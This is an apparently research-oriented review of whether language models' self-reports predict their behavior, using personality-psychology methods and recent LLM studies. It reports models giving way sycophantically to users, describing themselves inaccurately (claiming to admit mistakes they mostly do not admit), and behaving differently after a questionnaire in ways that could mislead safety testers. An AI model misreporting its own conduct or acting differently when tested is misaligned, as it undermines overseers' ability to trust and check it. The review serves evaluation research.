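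The larger models' gaps are harder to attribute to the tasks, because the same tasks did reflect people's self-reports. This reasoning assumes that a scenario that brings out compassion in people also does so in a model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but their human data cannot test it.

### One conversation or two?

Kocielnik and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the compatibility principle. They used 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, and the same four tasks as the earlier study. Their specific questions followed the theory of planned behavior, which holds that a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have.

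For each task, the researchers described two policies: avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game; relying on one's own judgment or deferring when uncertain in the sycophancy task; keeping confidence in line with accuracy or keeping it stable in the honesty task; and categorizing without bias or answering quickly and intuitively in the association test. The model rated statements about one policy from 1 to 7, then did the task, and the researchers scored how well its behavior fitted that policy. They did not tell the model to act consistently with its answers. Each model did this for both policies in 27 settings.

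In one condition, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, so the model's answers were still in context while it did the task. In the other, the task was in a new conversation without the questionnaire. The table gives the average correlations for the specific question and the Big Five trait that best predicted behavior. The last two columns give the correlations between the two conditions for self-reports and for behavior.

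| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Specific question, same conversation | Specific question, separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .07 | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .06 | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Within one conversation, models' answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with their behavior over the first three tasks, close to the human figure for intentions. Big Five scores did not predict behavior. Only 3 of their 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the 4 or so expected by chance.

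In separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behavior mostly survived for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. It disappeared because models' behavior in one condition was unrelated to their behavior in the other, even though they described their attitude to deferring in much the same way in both (last two columns). The questionnaire itself had changed what they did. Without it, they gave way to the user on about 55% of the dilemmas. They almost never gave way after questions about relying on their own judgment, and they gave way 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain.

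Even a questionnaire unrelated to the task changed the models' behavior. After answering the Big Five inventory, models gave way on 17% of the dilemmas instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. The inventory's items concern general traits such as openness and agreeableness, so the models were not following anything they had read about the tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the answers bring traits and values into the conversation, and that these influence what the model writes next.

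Asking a model about itself can mislead a safety check if the tester then measures its behavior in the same conversation. The model might say it isn't sycophantic and then resist pressure from the tester, yet give way half the time to users who haven't asked it first. The study of recorded daily life faced a similar risk, and its researchers could not make people forget the questions. A tester can avoid the risk with a model by measuring its behavior in a new conversation.

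Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to restore the lost links between self-reports and behavior by giving each model 30 different personas, such as a retired Saudi businessman. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the average correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations fell from .53 to .38.

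### How much do these correlations show?

The same-conversation average of .40 looks like the human result, but the correlations are calculated across settings of one model and depend heavily on the contrast between the two policies. In every task except the card game, the observations form two separate clusters, one for each policy, with no slope within either. In those tasks, the correlation mostly shows whether the policy a model rates higher is also the one its behavior fits better. This is useful to know, but it amounts to one comparison per model and task, repeated under 27 slightly different settings, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

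In each setting, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the scores for one policy from the scores for the other, then tested whether a larger difference in self-reports went with a larger difference in behavior. The correlation rose from .22 to .46 for the card game and fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy. For honesty it turned negative, at −.37, but the researchers set that result aside because the two honesty policies are not opposites. The card game therefore has the best evidence that self-reports and behavior change together within a conversation, even though it had the weakest link in the main analysis.

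The contrast between policies also gave the specific questions an advantage over the Big Five. A general inventory does not mention any policy, so it cannot produce two clumps. The researchers accept that the comparison is lopsided, and argue that specificity is the advantage they wanted to test. This is a fair reply, but the difference between .40 and roughly zero still cannot be attributed to better self-description alone.

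The study's treatment of implicit bias is more doubtful. It reports that 41 of 77 correlations were both significant and in the direction that theory predicts, but 8 of those 41 are negative correlations on the association test. The justification is that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the usual human correlation between stated and implicit attitudes is weakly positive, at about .15 to .25, so hardly anyone would have confidently predicted a strong negative one. A simpler interpretation is that the self-reports were wrong and the study counted their failure to predict behavior as a success. The models rated unbiased categorization above quick intuition, then paired names and words in line with stereotypes whichever policy they had just read about.

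The correlations also varied widely between models. For honesty in separate conversations, three models had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven had .15 or less, so few were near the average of .53. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, at .65 and .66. Qwen3 235B dropped from .72 to −.14. The correlations also depended on which question was asked. In the researchers' theory, perceived social pressure is the main influence on sycophancy, but answers about it correlated only .19 with behavior, even in the same conversation. The .47 comes from the questions about intention.

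The results differ when models are compared with one another, which is closer to what most human studies do with people. Models that reported more neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as people do (a standardized coefficient of .63), while the specific questions barely distinguished cautious models from bold ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 11 models, and the one other significant Big Five result was the opposite of what was expected. Still, a broad trait score may help in choosing between models even though it can't track how one model changes from setting to setting.

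### What happens when "it depends" is an allowed answer?

Nearly every comparison so far forced the model to take a side at some point. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, was more important, and used the answers to rank 16 values by each model's stated preferences. They also ranked the values by each model's revealed preferences, using its choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the order of the values matches.

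When models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between their answers varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then also allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The match improved markedly, rising from about .2 to about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas as well, the match fell to around zero or below for many models.

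The improvement came from keeping only the comparisons on which the model has a definite view. Models gave a neutral answer to at least 48% of the abstract questions when they could, so the forced version had recorded many preferences that were weak or absent. Excluding neutral answers also caused the later collapse. So many models answered "depends" in the dilemmas that few choices remained, and a ranking built from those few is mostly noise.

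A correlation near zero therefore describes these models' behavior poorly. A model that says its priorities depend on the situation, and then declines to rank them in particular situations, is arguably consistent, but the measure doesn't count this as agreement. The format can also change which models score best. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models showed a closer match between stated and revealed preferences (a rank correlation of .58), but only when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas did not. The other two formats showed no clear relationship.

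Mahajan and colleagues also reminded models of their stated values by putting each model's own ranking into its system prompt. This rarely improved the match between stated values and behavior, and made it worse for the Claude models. Yang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told the model to state its traits, identify the ones relevant to the situation and plan how to act consistently with them. This narrowed the gap for 12 of 13 models, but by changing their behavior to fit their self-descriptions. A self-report that holds only when the model is told to be consistent doesn't predict what the model will do when users simply ask for help.

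### Is the behavior too erratic to describe?

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) provides evidence that the weak correlations between self-reports and behavior aren't explained by models acting at random. If models did act at random, no self-report could predict their behavior, and we could learn little from the correlations about how well models describe themselves. Freedman and Toni had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, public policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. From each model's choices, they estimated how much weight it gave each attribute, and the resulting formula predicted 80% of its choices on new problems.

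In the same reply as the choice, the models also named the attribute that had mattered most, so the question matched the behavior as closely as possible in target, action, context and time. The attribute they named was the most influential one in the formula only 61% of the time. Random naming among four attributes would give 25%, so the models' stated reasons were informative, but they fit the formula less often than the choices did. Some of the mismatches may be the formula's mistakes, since it also gets one choice in five wrong.

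## How much behavior must be sampled before a self-report can be checked against it?

Freedman and Toni found a regular pattern in models' choices by analyzing many choices together. A test that records only a few acts can make an accurate self-report look wrong, because any one act depends on more than the actor's general tendencies. Personality psychologists argued about this problem for decades, and their main solution was to average over many acts. Averaging also works for models if the acts come from many different prompts.

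### Mischel's ceiling and Epstein's reply

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that traits predict behavior poorly. Trait scores seldom correlated above about .30 with behavior in a particular situation. Decades later, Mischel described the assumption he had attacked, which was that people keep the same rank order across situations, so that the most conscientious child in the classroom is also the most conscientious on the playground. Researchers had worked from that assumption since the 1920s without finding the consistency they expected.

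Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers had expected too much of single acts. He had students record their feelings and behavior every day for several weeks, then correlated each student's average for odd-numbered days with the average for even-numbered days. The correlations were often below .30 when he compared single days, but many reached .80 or more when each average covered about two weeks. According to *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a textbook chapter on the debate, averaging also raised the correlations among behavior, self-reports and other people's ratings above the usual ceiling of .30.

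A shy person may be talkative on a given day because of good news or old friends, but over many days such influences tend to cancel out. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of Funder's textbook, adds that people who call someone friendly usually mean how that person behaves over the long run, which is also what matters when choosing a roommate or an employee. A model's statement that it usually asks before making assumptions is likewise a claim about many conversations, so one conversation is weak evidence for or against it.

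Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, found a similar contrast by sampling moments at random. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches with alarms that went off at two unpredictable times a day, and recorded how they felt and what they were doing. They made 3,512 reports, about 84 each. Single reports were rarely very consistent, but averages were. Over three weeks, their stability was .79 for positive feelings and .81 for negative ones. Some of that stability could come from answering habits, since a student who favors high numbers will probably favor them every week. Diener and Larsen measured such habits, and removing their influence lowered the correlations only to .76 and .77. However, each correlation compared self-reports with other self-reports, so the study is evidence that the averages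 were stable but doesn't test whether they were accurate.

Some measures involve averaging that is easy to overlook. Diener and Larsen mention a 1936 study of punctuality that measured single acts and found little consistency between settings. A later study of delinquents used raters' judgments and found correlations of .42 for apathetic behavior and .52 for angry or defiant behavior. A rater who calls someone apathetic has already combined many occasions into one judgment.

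In the act-frequency approach of the psychologists David Buss and Kenneth Craik, calling someone dominant summarizes how often that person performs typically dominant acts over a period of time (Gosling, John and colleagues, 1998). A self-report of a trait is then an estimate of a frequency, which can be checked by counting the relevant acts. The approach didn't specify how to count them, and studies often relied on people's memories of their own or others' acts. Logs of an AI model's replies make memory unnecessary, but someone must still decide whether a particular reply counts as, for example, admitting a mistake.

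### How many occasions are enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average. If behavior on one occasion correlates r with behavior on another, the average of k occasions has this reliability:

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula follows from how averaging reduces noise. If behavior on a single occasion has a variance of 1, a share r of that variance comes from lasting differences between targets, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging k occasions leaves the variance from lasting differences unchanged and divides the noise variance by k. The reliable share is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the formula.

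If behavior on any two occasions correlates .20, a sample of four occasions has a reliability of .80/1.60, or .50, and a sample of twenty has a reliability of 4.0/4.8, or .83. Doubling the sample to forty raises reliability only to .91. A reliability of .80 takes 16 occasions, but it would take 76 if the correlation were only .05.

As the correction for unreliability implies, even a perfect self-report can't correlate with a behavioral measure more than the square root of that measure's reliability. This table assumes that single occasions correlate .20:

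| Occasions averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation for a perfect self-report | Correlation for a self-report that correlates .25 with one occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .45 | .25 |
| 4 | .50 | .71 | .40 |
| 20 | .83 | .91 | .51 |
| 100 | .96 | .98 | .55 |

Every row of the last column describes the same self-report. A researcher who checked it against a single act would find a correlation below Mischel's ceiling, and averaging over twenty acts would double that correlation. Averaging, like the correction for unreliability, doesn't help if the self-report is unrelated to behavior.

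### When averaging misleads

The formula assumes that errors on different occasions are independent. Two observations from the same bad evening are affected by the same mood, so averaging them removes less error than the formula predicts. Comparing odd and even days has the same weakness. A student who was ill for a week would seem listless on both the odd and the even days of that week, which would raise the correlation even though the listlessness was not a lasting part of the student's character.

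Averaging can also hide differences that matter. Two models might each give way in half of their disputes with users, but one gives way on matters of taste and holds firm on facts, while the other does the opposite. "I give way about half the time" is true of both, but a student checking a chemistry answer would be much better off with the first. Mischel objected to the older research on similar grounds, arguing that psychologists who looked only for a fixed rank order were looking for coherence in the wrong place. Epstein also warned that inappropriate averaging loses information and can even reduce reliability and validity. For instance, including acts unrelated to the trait only adds noise to the average.

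Diener and Larsen dealt with this by separating stability over time from consistency across situations. They compared the same students at work and at play, alone and in conversation, and in familiar and novel circumstances. Averages tended to be both stable and consistent, although how consistent they were depended on the person, the feeling and the pair of situations. A test of a model can likewise include an average for each kind of situation alongside the overall average, but each kind then needs enough observations of its own.

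### Many runs or many prompts?

Generalizability theory explains why repeating the same prompt, the easiest way to collect more behavior from a model, is often not enough. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the variation in a measure among its sources, then calculates how reliable the measure would be if researchers sampled more of each source. In *A Coordinated Analysis of Variance in Affect in Daily Life*, Scott, Sliwinski and colleagues divided the variation in people's moods into differences between people, between days and between moments.

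For language models, the sources could be:

- **Model:** lasting differences between models in their general tendency.
- **Model-by-prompt:** the way a particular model reacts to a particular prompt, beyond its general tendency and beyond the prompt's effect on all models.
- **Run-to-run:** differences between one model's answers when it receives the same prompt again.

With p prompts and n runs of each, the reliability of a comparison between models is:

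reliability = model variance / (model variance + model-by-prompt variance/p + run-to-run variance/(p × n))

Suppose the variance between models is 1, the model-by-prompt variance is 3 and the run-to-run variance is 6. A single answer then has a reliability of 1/10, or .10. The reliability of 100 answers depends on how many prompts they cover. With 100 runs of one prompt, the run-to-run part falls from 6 to .06, but the model-by-prompt part stays at 3 because every run includes the model's particular reaction to that prompt. The reliability is 1/4.06, or about .25, and more runs would not raise it above .25. With one run of each of 100 prompts, the two parts fall to .03 and .06, and the reliability is 1/1.09, or about .92. Ten runs of each of ten prompts would give about .74.

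A researcher who only repeats a prompt may not notice the problem. In this example, splitting the 100 runs into two halves and correlating the halves across models would give about .97, which would be correct for behavior on that prompt but badly misleading about behavior in general. Han and colleagues' card game carries a similar risk because its 27 settings all presented the same game, so they are closer to 27 runs of one prompt than to 27 different situations.

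At least some prompts should still be repeated, because otherwise nobody can separate a model's reaction to a prompt from chance. When a self-report is about one described situation, as Blandfort and Pawar's forecasts were, repeating that situation is the right check. With 100 runs, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so we can reject a forecast of 50% but not one of 15%.

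The formula applies when all the models receive the same prompts and the researcher only wants to compare them. A claim about an absolute rate, such as "I refuse 10% of requests," is harder to check because some prompts tend to provoke more refusals than others, whichever model receives them. A batch of unusually provocative prompts could raise every model's refusal rate by the same amount. The ranking would stay correct, but every accurate claim would look too low.

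### How quickly does a record of behavior become stable?

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks widely enough to answer this question for one kind of behavior: the working habits, rather than the success, of models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out a task in several steps. To find habits worth measuring, they had eight models do 17 tasks three times each. Three researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading all 408 records, and three language models also read them. Together they proposed 716 habits, which the team merged into 23. One is whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. Another is what the agent does when the user's requirements can't all be met.

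For the benchmark, 18 models did 86 new tasks three times each, producing 4,644 records. The tasks came from categories of requests that people make of Claude, such as help with household maintenance. The models could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. Another language model played the user and could also request revisions. An LLM judge then labeled every record for each habit without being told which model had produced it. Many of these labels were judgment calls. Three people who labeled a sample of the records all agreed only 47% of the time. When at least two of them agreed, the judge matched them in 84% of cases. A model's profile is the percentage of its records that received each label.

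To test how stable the profiles were, Song and colleagues built each model's profile from a random subset of the tasks and looked for the nearest profile among those built from the remaining tasks. They repeated this 1,000 times for each subset size. The last column below gives the average difference between a model's own two profiles, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no shared labels).

| Tasks in the subset | Matched to the same model | Matched to the same family | Difference between the model's two profiles |
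|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 64% | .39 |
| 9 (10%) | 80% | 99% | .15 |
| 17 (20%) | 86% | 99.9% | .11 |
| 43 (50%) | 90% | 100% | .09 |

Most of the improvement came early, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The remaining errors were between closely related models. Profiles of the three GPT-5.6 models differed from one another by an average of .07, and those of the Qwen models by .09, about as much as two halves of one model's record differ. The average difference between any two models was .20.

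But recognizing a model is easier than measuring one of its habits. A match draws on all 23 habits, so errors on a few of them have little effect. Checking a self-report about one habit requires a good record of that particular habit, and nine tasks may offer few chances to observe it, since some habits appear only in certain situations, such as when the requirements are impossible or the user criticizes the agent. Both subsets also drew on the same 17 areas of use and the same simulated user, so the high matching rates are good evidence that habits carry over to new tasks of a similar kind, but not to something like a week of unsupervised programming.

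### Self-reports of the same habits

Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit, using the same definitions as the judge. They asked each question ten times, varying the order of the options, and told the models to report their typical behavior rather than the ideal. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 34.8%, barely above chance.

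Each model's profile rested on 258 records, so a shortage of behavior is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches. The results for individual habits are more informative. For each habit, this selection gives the option that the 14 models chose most often, and how common that behavior was in their work:

| Habit | Most frequent self-report | Share of answers | Share of observed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
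| Using facts about the user | Lets them shape the answer | 100% | 96% |
| Explaining the result | Gives thorough reasons | 64% | 63% |
| Checking the first result | Shows no check | 76% | 60% |
| Handling requirements that conflict | Explains the conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Expressing certainty | Reaches one conclusion and states its limits | 100% | 31% |
| Keeping to requirements in later versions | Does so inconsistently | 68% | 27% |
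| Responding to criticism | Openly admits the mistake | 96% | 23% |
| Asking the user questions | Asks both before and after the first answer | 91% | 16% |

A model that does something in 60% of its tasks should choose that option every time when asked what it typically does, so a gap between 100% in self-reports and 60% in behavior isn't an error. The self-reports failed more clearly on admitting mistakes, which was the most frequent self-report for all 14 models, counting one tie, but the most common behavior for only one.

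People want an assistant to admit mistakes and state the limits of its conclusions, so the models may have described a good assistant instead of themselves. But the models also reported flaws. They usually said that they didn't check their first result, which was accurate, and that they followed requirements inconsistently, which happened less often than they reported. Song and colleagues therefore don't conclude that models have a general bias toward flattering answers.

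Some mismatches may have come from the sample of situations. The models chose "no web search" in 78% of their answers but went without searching in only 48% of their observed work. The question was about agent tasks in general, and a model may have answered as if it had no search tool, although this benchmark provided one. Such an answer could be accurate for many of the model's conversations with people even if it was wrong for the benchmark.

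### Which situations belong in the sample?

To check a self-report about typical behavior, researchers need to observe behavior in typical situations. Reis and Gosling (2010) describe what people lose in a laboratory, including their usual surroundings, goals and companions, and the option of getting up and doing something else. Vazire and Mehl avoided this problem by using audio recorders to sample the students' daily lives. Researchers who test models often have a language model invent the situations, but these scenarios have so far been poor predictors of what models do elsewhere. Samples of real requests are a more natural starting point, where users' privacy allows them.

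AgentHabit's averages aren't necessarily representative of real use, even though it started from categories of real use. The researchers kept only categories in which an agent could reasonably proceed in several ways, and wrote one task for each subcategory, so an uncommon kind of request counts as much as a common one. Suppose a model asks clarifying questions in 80% of programming tasks and 20% of travel tasks. A test with equal numbers of each would put its overall rate at 50%. If 80% of its real work were programming and the rest travel, the true rate would be 68%, and a self-report of about 70% would be right despite contradicting the test. Researchers who know how often each kind of request occurs can correct for this by weighting the results.

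A model's situation also includes the instructions that companies add. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to use decorative symbols throughout its answers, the share of its work labeled as using them rose from 16.5% to 98.4%. An instruction to use code mainly for checking results raised the share for that behavior only from 0.4% to 1.2%. A self-report about formatting could therefore be accurate in one company's product and wrong in another's, so it needs to be tested under several sets of instructions.

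Representative samples often miss rare behavior, even when it is serious. If a model reveals private data in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 258 conversations has about a 97% chance of containing no such case. When researchers see no cases in n independent trials, they can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1.2% for 258 trials, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. If the 258 trials are three runs of each of 86 tasks, they rule out even less, because runs of the same task are not fully independent.

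The usual methods of building tests make self-reports about rare behavior even harder to check. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* mentions a recommendation to drop questionnaire items that fewer than 20% of people endorse, since these do little to distinguish one person from another, but notes that they may be the items that matter most to someone trying to change a person's behavior. A benchmark that kept only the habits on which models differ would likewise drop a dangerous habit that every model showed once in a thousand tasks.

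Researchers can look for rare behavior by writing prompts likely to provoke it. One documented case is enough to refute a self-report of "never". A self-report of "rarely" is harder to check, because researchers can't infer much about ordinary use from the rate in provocative prompts unless they also know how often such situations arise. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of medical emergencies, and emergencies make up 1 in 1,000 of its conversations. Its overall rate is 1 in 20,000, so "I almost never give dangerous advice" would be accurate, even though 1 in 20 people who asked it for help in an emergency would get dangerous advice. To detect this, a tester would have to ask the model specifically about emergencies and check its answer against a separate sample of them.

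## Who should rate a model's behavior, and how many raters are needed?

A tester who has collected a sample of emergencies still needs someone to decide which of the model's answers were dangerous. Raters often disagree, as the people who labeled agents' records for Song and colleagues did. Averaging over many raters cancels their separate errors but not the ones they share, so the choice of raters matters as much as their number. Language models that rate other models may well share many errors.

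### How to read a multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to look for shared errors. It treats every score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. A rating of someone's cheerfulness depends partly on how cheerful the person is and partly on rating habits, such as giving likable people high marks for everything. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other.

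One of their examples comes from 124 first-year students of clinical psychology. The students rated themselves and three teammates with whom they had lived for six days. These are the correlations for three of the 22 traits, using the median of the three teammates' ratings:

| | Teammates: assertive | Teammates: cheerful | Teammates: serious | Self: assertive | Self: cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
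| Teammates: assertive | (.82) | | | | |
| Teammates: cheerful | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| Teammates: serious | −.15 | −.19 | (.70) | | |
| Self: assertive | **.46** | .36 | −.15 | | |
| Self: cheerful | .09 | **.24** | −.25 | .23 | |
| Self: serious | −.04 | −.11 | **.31** | −.05 | −.12 |

The numbers in parentheses are the reliabilities of the teammates' ratings. The bold numbers are the self-other agreement for each trait. Campbell and Fiske check four things:

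1. The bold numbers should be clearly above zero. All three are.
2. Each bold number should be higher than the other correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings in its row and column. Cheerfulness fails, because its .24 is lower than the .36 between self-rated assertiveness and teammate-rated cheerfulness. Calling oneself assertive was a better sign of seeming cheerful to teammates than calling oneself cheerful was.
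3. Each bold number should also be higher than the correlations between different traits rated by the same source. Cheerfulness fails again, because teammates' ratings of cheerfulness and assertiveness correlated .37.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same way whoever rates them. Here they are: assertiveness goes with cheerfulness, and neither goes with seriousness.

Given the rest of the matrix, the correlation of .24 for cheerfulness is doubtful support for the self-ratings. A researcher who had measured only cheerfulness might have considered it modest support.

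The methods also need to be independent. The staff who assessed these students also rated their assertiveness, and those ratings correlated .71 with the teammates' ratings, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings first. Campbell and Fiske describe independence as a matter of degree. They treat agreement as evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. By this standard, agreement between two copies of one LLM judge is evidence only of reliability. Agreement between an LLM judge and a person is better evidence of validity.

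In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to fix weaknesses in the 1959 rules. Raw correlations mix the effects of method with measurement error, and the rules include no significance tests. Marsh and colleagues measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimate the correlations with the error removed, and test each rule statistically. Their example uses data from 18,047 students, so a study of 25 models is too small for this approach. They also point out that a difference between methods isn't always an error. If daily users find a model warm and safety testers find it cold, both groups may be right about the behavior they have seen.

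### Target, rater and relationship effects

The matrix treats "teammates" as a single method, although individual teammates differ. The social relations model, developed by the psychologist David Kenny and colleagues, divides each rating further:

rating = overall average + target effect + rater effect + relationship effect + error

Suppose several people rate the caution of several models on a seven-point scale, and the overall average is 4. Model A averages 5 across all raters, so its target effect is +1. One rater, Ann, averages 4.5 across all models, so her rater effect is +0.5. We would therefore expect Ann to give model A a 5.5 (4 + 1 + 0.5). If she gives it a 7, the remaining 1.5 points are a mix of error and the relationship effect, which is Ann's particular view of model A.

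Researchers can separate target effects from rater effects only if several raters each rate several of the same targets. To separate the relationship effect from error, they also need repeated ratings. Studies that use ratings from people who know the target rarely meet these conditions. Each informant in Vazire and Mehl's study rated only one student, so a high rating from a mother could reflect the student, the mother's tendency to rate everyone highly, or her fondness for this particular child. Researchers who study models can avoid this problem because one rater can read the outputs of every model.

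The relationship effect to worry about with LLM judges is favoritism toward their own developer's models. Researchers can prevent it by never letting a judge rate its developer's models, but then each developer's models have a different set of judges. If one developer's judge is unusually strict, that developer's models don't receive its low ratings and look better than they should.

Even a well-estimated target effect isn't necessarily accurate, because it includes any mistake that all the raters make about the target.

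### Who knows a model well?

When people are rated, the best-informed raters are usually family and close friends, who see the target in private. No rater has quite the same access to a language model. A daily user sees many of its replies, but only to their own requests, and those replies depend on how the user writes. Someone who reads conversations from many users sees a wider range of behavior and can read several models' conversations in the same way. An LLM judge could do this on a large scale. Developers can sometimes also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to hearing a friend's private thoughts, but the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

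Most raters in studies of models have been more like strangers, who have chatted with a model for a few minutes or read a handful of its responses. Strangers' ratings of people agree only weakly with those people's self-reports, so low correlations between these raters' ratings and models' self-reports aren't surprising.

### Why prompted characters reveal little about the model

Two early studies compared self-reports with observers' ratings by having one model play many characters. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt contained five adjectives for a high or low level of one Big Five trait, such as "energetic" or "unenergetic" for extraversion. The prompt also set a task, such as interviewing someone for a job or planning a trip. Each of 500 people did a task with one chatbot and then rated its personality.

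Self-reports correlated .58 with users' ratings for agreeableness, but only .33 for neuroticism, .25 for conscientiousness, .23 for openness and .20 for extraversion. The correlations also varied widely by task. For extraversion, the correlation was .40 when the chatbot helped with problems in public service work and .03 when it gave emotional support.

Zou and colleagues used Campbell and Fiske's approach to study the questionnaires. Scores for the same trait on three different questionnaires had an average correlation of .85 or more, which they count as evidence that different methods converge. But the same chatbot answered all three, with the same adjectives in its prompt, so this is closer to evidence of reliability. Within each questionnaire, scores for different traits had an average absolute correlation of just over .50. Agreeableness is the only trait for which the correlation between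 chatbots' and users' ratings was higher than that.

The correlation for extraversion is low partly because the adjectives made little difference to what users saw. In the job interviews, chatbots with high-extraversion adjectives rated themselves 4.86 out of 5 on average, and those with low-extraversion adjectives rated themselves 1.32. Users rated the two groups 3.70 and 3.40. Users saw a large difference in agreeableness, with averages of 4.20 and 1.57.

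Self-reports also failed to predict how much users liked the experience, with no correlation above .19. Users' ratings of the chatbot's personality predicted this much better, reaching .76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. However, the comparison favors user ratings because the same person rated both the personality and the experience. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may have given high marks for everything.

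In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) replaced the human users with AI observers. They had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with a name, an age, a gender and an assigned level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. For each character, GPT-4o also played 15 observers, made up of five relatives, five friends and five people from work. Every observer had five conversations with the character, set in everyday situations, and then rated it on a 50-item personality questionnaire. The character rated itself on the same questionnaire.

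The characters' self-reports correlated between .93 and .97 with their assigned levels. The observers' average ratings correlated about .85 with the assigned levels on every trait except openness, where the figure was .55. To find out which source was closer to what people saw, Huang and Hadfi collected 16 human ratings, each from someone who had read five of a character's conversations:

| Trait | Human ratings and self-reports | Human ratings and AI observers |
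|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .42 |

The observers matched the human ratings better on three traits, and the self-reports matched them very slightly better on the other two. With only 16 ratings, these differences are uncertain. The .63 for agreeableness, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about .20 to .86.

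The characters also rated themselves nearly a full point less agreeable than the observers did, on a five-point scale. One character, Ethan, had the lowest possible level of agreeableness and gave himself 1.7, while the observers gave him 3.0. When a colleague asked for advice, Ethan suggested leaving things as they were and apologized for not being more helpful. A reader would probably find that more timid than disagreeable. Post-training may have made GPT-4o too polite to be rude when prompted to be, and the self-ratings didn't reflect that politeness.

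Adding observers improved the match with the assigned levels, but the gains leveled off after five to seven. Huang and Hadfi suggest this as the best number for practical use, and compare it to the roughly five people in someone's closest social circle. But the improvement may simply have come from seeing more behavior rather than from having more raters, since each new observer brought five new conversations. All the observers were also GPT-4o, so adding more would not have removed any mistakes typical of that model. The leveling off therefore shows only that more copies of the same rater added little, and the ratings may still have been inaccurate.

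Neither study provides much evidence about how well GPT-4o knows its own tendencies. When Huang and Hadfi gave a character the questionnaire, its prompt still contained the assigned personality. A character told that it is "timid, silent, unsociable" can deny being the life of the party by reading its instructions, which is enough to explain correlations above .9. All the characters ran on the same model, so the differences between them also came from the prompts. These studies test whether an assigned personality shows in conversation. To test self-knowledge, researchers have to compare models that describe themselves without being assigned a personality.

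### Twenty-five models rated by people and judges

Contreras did this with 25 models from 17 developers. The 300 questionnaire items were 240 statements to agree or disagree with and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses. Statistical analysis of the models' answers grouped 100 of the statements into five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, organizing answers and showing engagement.
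- **Deference:** keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and ready to refuse.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, introductions and offers that nobody requested.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users and gave each one to all 25 models five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the responses on the five factors, but no judge scored responses from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the responses on the same factors, giving 906 ratings. Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model and correlated the averages with the models' self-reports.

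The table includes the highest correlation that the measures' unreliability allows, and the observed correlation corrected for that unreliability.

| Factor | Self-reports and people | Highest possible | Corrected | Self-reports and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
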